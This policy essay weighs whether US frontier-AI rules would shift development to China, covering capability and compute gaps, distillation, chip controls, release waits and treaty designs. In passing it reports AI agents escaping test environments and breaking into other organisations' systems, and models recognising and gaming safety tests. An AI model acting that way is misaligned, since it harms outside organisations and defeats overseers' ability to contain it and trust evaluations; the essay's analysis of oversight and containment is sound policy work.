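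The Chinese company Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order, promising access that no border could interrupt. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence, and the release is good evidence that a rival will use an American restriction to attract customers. But a frontier model takes far longer than a day to build, so at most the order affected when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and how the company advertised it. The order would affect development later, if revenue from customers who switched in June helped fund a better Chinese model next year. The order also seems unusually likely to drive customers away, because it came without warning and singled out foreigners. A testing period known in advance would be less disruptive, since a foreign customer such as a German bank could plan around it.

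### How far behind Chinese developers are

Relocation therefore looks unlikely under mild rules. Replacement depends on whether Chinese developers could build what American ones gave up, and how soon.

The most careful public estimate of the gap comes from CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

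p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when capability and difficulty match. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 sets of tests, and scaled the scores so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

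The gap varied a lot between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating software between programming languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. It did much worse on tests that developers couldn't see in advance, which suggests that the public tests overstate its ability. Part of the difference between the two sets of results may arise because two models that both score above 90% have little room left to differ.

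More recent evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American evaluation in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had concluded, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, that a safe six-month lag no longer existed in this field. It cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its makers had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, but a lag that short is worrying if a country relies on it to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

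The US lead over China has also grown at times. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks it on an index that Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to 9 that November. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Fable 5 five points above Kimi K3, whereas the trend up to January 2025 would have put China ahead by now.

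Most of these figures compare publicly available models, and companies in either country may have better ones they haven't released. A reasonable working estimate of the lead in general ability is six to nine months, the range that both Wang and David Sacks give, with a shorter lead in some dangerous abilities.

### The gap in computing power

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, so the site equals about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. The uncertainty range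 is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

Comparing two sites can mislead because China might have many medium-sized ones, but national estimates also put the United States far ahead in computing power. Wang puts the ratio at about 7 to 1, and Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about 9 to 1. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, because more American companies share the national total. That might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, close to the square root of 3.5, because the number of ideas grows more slowly than the number of experiments.

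On this view, American companies could spend part of their computing power on safety and still do research as fast as Chinese ones. Parrack also doubts that working at full speed always produces faster progress. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and scrapped a release after its agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, which set it back by weeks or months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Parrack considers the objection that the 3.5-to-1 advantage could shrink or disappear if China pooled its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs apart.

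The importance of computing power depends on what drives progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of its theoretical speed, Horinger could do 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. So a Chinese company with Anthropic's methods and access to one large domestic site would already have enough computing power for a training run of that size.

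But it doesn't have those methods, and finding new ones takes many experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The American advantage in computing power therefore does more to maintain the country's rate of discovery than to stop others from using a discovery once it leaks. So secrecy matters more to the lead than it would seem from the data centres alone.

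Chinese developers have also learned to get more from fewer resources. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of CAISI's seven comparisons, which ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Cheap models win customers and revenue, but they don't necessarily put a company at the frontier.

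### Do chip controls slow China?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If the restrictions work, China has less capacity to replace American development.

Huawei's difficulties are good evidence that export controls work. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Huawei trails Nvidia in both the power of each chip and the number it makes, and will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power. A large part of the reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get about nine times as much computing as Huawei from each unit of memory by then, up from nearly three times now.

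Chinese companies can train on domestic chips, but with difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. However, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, a determined company can already train large models without Nvidia chips, though perhaps not the best ones.

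Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have failed. After three years of tighter restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and they suspect that scarcity led Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, similarly describes Chinese companies turning to open models built on "good enough" technology. Washington later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, even though it was better than the available domestic chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't pursuing AGI above all else.

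The gap between American and Chinese AI might have narrowed faster without export controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they failed. There were also many ways around the controls, including smuggling and renting chips abroad, so their record doesn't show what strict controls would do. Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes sense if the government is willing to accept slower progress now so that other countries will find it harder to stop that progress later.

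The size of the stakes is clearer than the effect so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
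|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement on smuggling, renting and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Under either policy, China's own factories make a large difference by 2030. Rhodium expects a muddle between the two policies. It also presents the opposing argument of Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. If strict enforcement caused the faster growth, the ratio in 2030 would be 5, the same as under loose rules with slow growth. The controls would then have provided only a temporary advantage, lasting several years.

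### What followers learn from the leader

A follower can learn from the leader's published papers, from models with downloadable weights, and from the answers of closed models. It also learns what is possible, which saves it from spending money on ideas that lead nowhere. If Chinese developers rely heavily on these sources, slowing the American leaders would slow the Chinese developers too, and leakage could even be negative.

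The best figures are for distillation, or training on another model's answers. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which it says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. In SCSP's breakdown, operators linked to Alibaba account for more than 28.8 million exchanges, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release, which suggests that MiniMax wanted answers from the newest model.

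The House committees go further and conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is harder to establish, because the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside the company has verified them. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing of the gap doesn't prove distillation was the cause, and it credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

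The quantities are consistent with the exchanges playing a supporting role in training. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), the total would be about 90 billion tokens. Developers now train large models on many trillions, so the exchanges couldn't have taught a model most of what it knows, though they could have taught it a great deal about writing software or using tools, which the operators reportedly asked about. DeepSeek's small share also counts somewhat against the theory, since its models were among the best in China.

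American companies also learn from Chinese developers. They now build products on Chinese open-weight models, and the House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as part of their investigation. If American developers stopped publishing or releasing models, Chinese developers could still learn from one another's work.

An example shows how much dependence on American models could matter. Suppose China is eight months behind and advances as fast as the United States when it has American models to copy, but at 60% of that speed when it doesn't. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at a point American companies would reach in 12 months. If the United States halts now, Chinese developers can still copy everything up to the last American model, so they catch up to it after eight months, as they would have anyway. After that they have nothing left to copy,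 so the progress that would have taken American companies 12 months takes them 20 months.

| | When somebody reaches the danger point |
|---|---|
| No halt | Month 12 |
| American halt, China doesn't depend on the leader | Month 20 |
| American halt, China depends on the leader for 40% of its speed | Month 28 |

In this example, the follower's dependence on copying doubles the time gained, from 8 months to 16. The 40% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. The slowdown also comes late, because for the first eight months the follower has as much to copy as before.

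The effect on imitators also depends on whether a rule delays release or pauses training. If a developer finishes a model but waits three months to release it, imitators go three months without access to its answers while the developer's own research continues. Pausing training while current models stay online instead gives imitators more time to use those models.

### China's rules and its answer to the slowdown

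China already regulates AI, contrary to the claim that it won't. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. This gives China more power to stop a release than California has under SB 53.

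These rules, however, control what public services say as well as how safe they are, and passing them doesn't prove that a model can't help build a weapon. They also apply only at public deployment, so they don't stop a company from training a dangerous model that it never releases to the public. In September 2025, Chinese authorities published a separate framework that covers loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is voluntary.

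The Chinese government worries about AI but does not want to slow its development. In September 2026, as Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were calling for a slower pace, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including threats to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The state-run *Global Times* published experts' arguments that nobody can escape shared risks by winning a race (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The Foreign Ministry called the slowdown proposals fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy.

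On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the start of training on its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down too. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected US calls to slow frontier research. "Development is paramount," he said. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the debate from a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

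Gao accepts more regulation than the headline suggests. He would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are among those Amodei fears. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wants evidence and the market to determine the pace, but he also proposed treating AI safety like safety in civil aviation, where companies must meet strict requirements. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

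All three said that China should carry on, and none said it should speed up because American companies were slowing down. Their remarks are a reason not to rely on American restraint to inspire Chinese restraint, but they are not evidence that American restraint causes more Chinese development. Public remarks by advisers are also a poor guide to what companies will do if they have a chance to take the lead.

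### Is Chinese development more dangerous?

The answer probably depends on the danger. Chinese models are less capable overall, which makes them less likely to escape control or to give someone an ability that nobody had before. The known escapes have happened at the frontier, in the United States. Parrack notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. There is little reason to assume that all work moving from San Francisco to Hangzhou would be done less carefully there.

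Chinese development looks more hazardous when it comes to misuse, because many Chinese companies release their models' weights. NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, and the House committees write that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe attacks on several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American model with the same abilities would be easier to monitor and switch off if it ran only on its developer's servers.

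Outsiders can study an open-weight model better than a closed one. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 itself, on cloud chips, instead of relying on the company's service. But tests are becoming less informative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gone in a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could behave differently elsewhere.

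Tests of released models also can't show how a company treats its unreleased ones. Comparing the danger of an accident during development would require knowing how well each company contains its models, what has gone wrong internally, and whether managers halted work when it did. American companies have disclosed some of this, often after an outsider noticed. Without similar disclosure from China, a lack of known escapes there could mean that companies contain their models well or that they keep escapes secret. A relative hazard somewhat below one for loss of control, and perhaps two or more for misuse, seems defensible, but the evidence can't support more exact estimates.

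### Three rules compared

Transparency duties like those in SB 53 would cause almost no leakage. They stop little work, so there is little to move or replace, and relocating would cost far more than writing reports.

A rule requiring testing and a three-month wait before release would probably lead some customers to switch to foreign models. But if the American lead is eight months, a new American model would still be about five months ahead of its Chinese rivals when it came out. Customers who want the best model would have little reason to switch, and imitators would have to wait as well. The delay wouldn't grow with each model as long as companies could train the next one while testing the last. The rule's weakness is that it wouldn't address a model that causes harm inside the company before release, as OpenAI's agents did.

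A three-year national halt is much harder to judge. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each country uses half of its own for frontier development. An American halt would stop 4.5 units of work. If China then devoted all its computing power to frontier development, it would add 0.5 units, a leakage rate of 11%. Even if the added work were twice as dangerous, 78% of the halt's benefit would remain. China can't replace most of what American companies do because it doesn't have enough chips.

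That comforting figure depends on three assumptions. If the ratio fell to 3 to 1, as in Rhodium's least favourable case for 2030, the leakage rate would be 33% and only a third of the benefit would remain. If a quarter of the American work moved to countries without a halt and was as dangerous there as at home, only 53% of the benefit would remain even at 9 to 1. A halt that lasted years would give companies and researchers a strong reason to try to move. If the danger lies at a single point, China could reach it by continuing its own work, 8 to 16 months later than the Americans would have.

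The following estimates are rough judgements from these figures, not measurements.

| Rule | Stopped work that reappears abroad | Time gained if the danger lies at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Almost none | None directly |
| Testing and a three-month wait before release | 0–10%, possibly negative | Up to 3 months, for dangers that begin with release |
| Three-year national halt | 10–35%, or more if companies can relocate | 8–16 months |

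The halt would also become riskier the longer it lasted. For roughly the first eight months, Chinese developers would still be catching up with existing models, so the halt would give safety researchers time without putting China ahead. After that, China would lead, and safety would depend on Chinese caution. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) concludes that a country considering a pause must seriously pursue reciprocal restraint from China. On these figures, it would have about eight months to secure that restraint before China took the lead.

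## Rules designed to limit leakage

A rule's design partly determines how much frontier development it pushes abroad. A ban on large training runs inside a country gives companies a reason to train elsewhere, but a requirement that every company selling there test its models does not. The table lists five designs, the part of the leakage objection each one answers, and how each is most likely to fail.

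| Design | Claim it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access rule | Companies and customers will escape abroad | Companies leave the market or keep their best models in-house |
| Wait shorter than the lead | The country will fall behind | Repeated waits add up until the lead is gone |
| Rule that binds once others match it | Rivals will carry on regardless | Nobody can check whether they match it |
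| Trade restrictions on outsiders | Rivals gain by staying out | Rivals retaliate or race faster |
| Sharing safety methods | Work abroad is more dangerous | The methods also make models more capable |

### Market-access rules

A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells or deploys a product in a country, wherever they developed it. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company, European or foreign, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Dubai, the Act would still apply as long as it had European customers. Those customers couldn't avoid the rules by switching to a Chinese developer, because the Act would cover that developer too.

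The American state laws have a similar reach. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a Texan company with customers in Manhattan falls under it. California's SB 53 identifies developers by how much computing power they use for training, regardless of where they are based.

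That reliance on computing power could let some foreign models escape the rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate models below that threshold. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. A foreign company with efficient methods might therefore sell a very capable model in California without meeting the law's definition.

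Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how companies respond to regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade, or leave the market if they find both too expensive. If companies evade, the regulator either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion.

Suppose a market is worth 10 to a company and complying with its rules costs 4. Evading them costs 1 and carries a 20% chance of a fine of 10, for an average cost of 3, so the company evades. If the regulator doubles the chance of catching it to 40%, the average cost of evading rises to 5 and the company complies. But if complying cost 12 and the regulator caught every evader, evading would cost 11, and the company would leave because both options would cost more than the market is worth.

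The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, while SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue probably complies with SB 53 because complying is cheap, and would have much less reason to obey an expensive rule with the same penalty. Fines also give a regulator little power over a company that earns nothing in Europe but publishes its model's weights, which Europeans could still download.

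Lancieri and colleagues write that when a company withdraws from a country, citizens there lose access to the technology but are at least safe from its harms. This is true of harms like a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not of an AI catastrophe, because a model that escapes from a data centre in Nevada can do as much damage in Belgium whether or not Belgians were allowed to use it. A market-access rule therefore does little to reduce catastrophic risk unless companies take the same precautions everywhere.

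### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes do apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because the EU so often causes it. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers around the world after the EU required them. Bradford gives five conditions:

1. The jurisdiction has a large market that companies don't want to lose.
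2. It has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Investors can take their money elsewhere, but 450 million Europeans will mostly stay where they are.
5. Making one product for the whole world is cheaper or easier than making a separate version for the strict market.

The fifth condition matters most for AI catastrophes, and whether it holds depends on what the rule requires. A developer can easily show a warning label or switch on a filter only for European users, but it can't easily train a separate frontier model for them. Once an outside expert has tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, the result is just as useful elsewhere, so one state's testing requirement may benefit everyone. CSIS reports that Illinois has approved a law, SB 315, that requires third-party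 evaluation, a requirement that California and New York both dropped from the final texts of their laws.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to AI in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of it to have a Brussels effect, particularly for what the Act calls high-risk products sold by large American companies. They also expected companies to be less willing to make separate versions if a rule affected an early stage of development, because every later stage would have to be separate too.

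Lancieri and colleagues are more doubtful about a Brussels effect for AI. They think it is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments now treat AI as a matter of national power and will push back against foreign rules. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing power and training data, and to cooperate selectively in others. Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the academic article behind their model, describes a trade-off in which companies can exploit gaps between countries' rules if they differ, but the market fragments if every country insists on its own.

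The record so far doesn't clearly fit either forecast. CSIS found the same four duties in nearly all the American and international frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. But companies had voluntarily adopted such frameworks before any of these laws took effect. Much of the agreement probably comes from legislators copying industry practice, so it is weak evidence about whether companies would adopt a costly European rule worldwide.

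### Models that stay inside the company

Market-access rules take effect when a product reaches the market, but a developer may use a frontier model before then to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them access that no customer would get, such as permission to change code or launch training runs. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, before any customer was involved.

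The three enacted laws only partly cover internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model isn't due until a third party gets access. But both laws require large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They also require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word.

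The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that this would include most models used inside companies in Europe. But the detailed report on a model's abilities is not due until the company places the model on the market. The Act does not cover a model that an American company uses only in San Francisco, even if the model endangers Europeans.

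A strict rule on release could even make this problem worse. If a developer can't sell a model without expensive tests, it may keep the model and use it to speed up its research. The work stays in the country, but regulators know less about it. Kwon and Casper stress that a model used only internally doesn't produce the complaints, press coverage and outside research that products on the market do. A regulator also might not notice a model changing. A developer might assess a model in January, fine-tune it every day in February without making any single change large enough to report, and have a much more capable model by March.

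Legislators can fix some of this while keeping the advantages of a market-access rule by making a company's right to sell any model depend on how it handles all its models, including those it never sells. The company would still gain nothing by moving its headquarters. Enforcing this condition would be much harder, since a regulator would need inspectors inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants in the United States already have such inspectors.

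### A wait shorter than the lead

Amodei's November 2026 plan would mainly regulate how AI companies use their own models internally, and it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its best-known part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Once a company had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using that model to improve later ones (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could then lengthen the wait substantially.

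Such a wait reduces a country's lead much less than a pause of the same length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work 25% faster than the old one did. During a 90-day wait, they do work with the old model that would have taken 72 days with the new one, so they lose 18 days. The loss is larger if the new model speeds up their work by more.

| Length of wait | Time lost if the new model speeds up research by 25% | Time lost if it doubles the speed |
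|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

This is sensible, since the rule slows a company most when its models are improving themselves fastest. But the losses add up. If a company trained three such models a year, each with a 90-day wait, it would lose 54 days a year in the milder case and 135 in the other. Against a rival that didn't slow down, a lead of six to nine months would last three to five years in the milder case and 16 months to two years in the other. An agency that wanted to keep the country ahead would have to adjust the wait as the lead changed.

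Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. The small leads between companies may also explain it. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports Amodei's observation that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company acting alone can wait only as long as its small lead over other American companies without falling behind them, but a law that bound all of them could allow a wait as long as the country's lead over China.

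Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. That is an overestimate, because it assumes no progress during the waits. On the figures above, the delay would be between 17 and 42 days. Amodei answers that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Neither point does much to answer Häggström's arithmetic, so the case for the plan depends on the longer wait and on a law that makes everyone observe it.

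The wording leaves room for evasion. A developer could train a series of slightly better models, none with "significantly" greater capabilities than the last. It could also describe capability research as safety work, and Anthropic's version of the wait allows safety work. Amodei's plan gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly to catch such evasion. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks the debate suffers because nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it.

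### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Opponents call it regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Amodei had mentioned this accusation in September.

The suspicion is reasonable. Responding to the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place benefits if everyone holds their position. Lancieri and colleagues describe capture elsewhere in technology policy. For example, they say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent it from enforcing European law.

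The details of the November plan fit the charge less well. Small competitors would be exempt. The waiting period would most burden the company with the best new model, which was Anthropic when Amodei proposed it. According to Parekh, a government agency could also block a training run, and compliance wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI called for shared limits on capability but gave government no role in enforcing them, which is closer to the self-regulation Karpf objects to.

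Regulatory capture is a separate problem from leakage, since a rule could enrich Anthropic and still make the world safer, or hurt Anthropic and push work to China. Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by having people with no stake in any developer set the thresholds, and by checking whether a rule would still look worthwhile if a different company were ahead.

### Rules that bind once others match them

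A government that worries its rivals won't hold back can make its own restraint conditional on theirs. Congress could pass a limit on AI training that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. Some of the recommendations in Anthropic's scaling policy are already conditional in this way.

Matching suits a weakest-link good particularly well. In the earlier three-country example, A risked contributing 6 and getting nothing if B or C stayed out. If A promises to contribute only when B and C do, it gains 4 if they agree and loses nothing if they refuse. All three can safely make the same promise.

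The promise is also believable, because A and B would have no reason to go ahead without C. With the summation good, by contrast, a unit cost 12 and brought each country 10, so A and B would each still come out 8 ahead if they both paid without C. C can guess that they will go ahead whatever they say, and it gains 20 by staying out instead of 18 by joining.

Restraint in AI development lies between the two. A country can usually lower the danger somewhat by stopping alone, and a purely conditional rule gives up that benefit while the country waits for the other. A better law would probably require testing, security and incident reporting from the start, because they reduce the country's lead only slightly, and make a long delay or a cap on capability depend on matching action abroad. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) favour a similar order, starting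 with American rules and expanding them into an international agreement, partly because they expect slower American progress to slow Chinese imitators too.

A condition that is too demanding may never be met. In 1996 governments agreed on a ban on all nuclear tests that would take effect only once 44 named countries had ratified it. Some of them, including the United States and China, still haven't, so the treaty isn't in force thirty years later. A conditional AI rule should name only the countries whose restraint it needs, which for now may be only the United States and China.

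In their proposed treaty, Scholefield and colleagues use "conditional" to mean that a pause depends on how dangerous a model is rather than on what other countries do. Developers could train models above a certain amount of computing power only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies' security and management, and the institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. This approach avoids stopping harmless work, but it relies on tests that aren't yet adequate. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether regulators should have to prove danger or developers should have to prove safety.

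### Why matching depends on verification

A promise to match is worth little if nobody can tell whether the other side has kept it. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2.5 and the other gets 0. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but holding back is the better bet only if a country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

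If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the honest country to resume its own work and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the necessary level of trust falls from 67% to about 17%. Good inspection can therefore make an agreement possible between two countries that each think the other will probably cheat. It also reduces a cheat's expected gain.

Some limits are much easier to verify than others. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who favour limits on computing power because chips are physical, countable and made by few suppliers. Satellites can spot a large data centre, as Epoch AI's study of the site in Inner Mongolia showed, but they can't reveal what its chips are doing. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set oversight thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous work but requires inspectors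 to watch many more sites, and better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated.

Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify between countries, because it concerns what employees do with an existing model, which only someone inside the company could check. The US and Chinese governments would be unlikely to let each other's officials into the offices of Anthropic or DeepSeek, so both would need evaluators they could trust to report violations without passing on trade secrets. A limit on large training runs looks more practical for a first agreement, even if the waiting period is the better domestic rule.

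### Trade restrictions and clubs

Countries can also make it expensive to stay outside an agreement. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. They also planned to restrict products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could get an exemption if it followed the same limits.

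These restrictions dealt with both free riding and leakage. A company gained little by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty if it could no longer sell to members, and each new member made staying out more costly. Suppose joining costs a country 6, and it loses 1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. It stays out if there are five members but joins if there are seven, which puts more pressure on the next country. Members also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. By 2009, every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

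Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that had uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, and could refuse to export advanced chips to countries that failed. A developer would then lose by moving to a country with lax rules. Similarly, in international aviation, the United States can stop airlines from opening new American routes if their home country's safety oversight falls short.

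Import bans would be difficult to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but they can't tell from a car whether its designers used a certified AI model. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same problem when they considered restricting goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. They decided that such restrictions weren't feasible. Export controls on chips would work better because chips are easier to trace. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move its most dangerous work into military programs.

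The bigger difference from the ozone rules is China's size. Most countries could accept the ozone rules with little loss, and being shut out of trade would have hurt them badly. China makes many of the goods that club members would have to refuse, and it has its own AI industry. A club could probably keep developers from moving to a small country with cheap power and no rules, but it would have much less chance of forcing China to join.

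### Threatening China

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. This threat answers the claim that a rival always gains by continuing to race. If racing is worth 5 to China and a deal is worth 4, China will race, but it will take the deal if the United States can credibly threaten to reduce the value of racing to 3.

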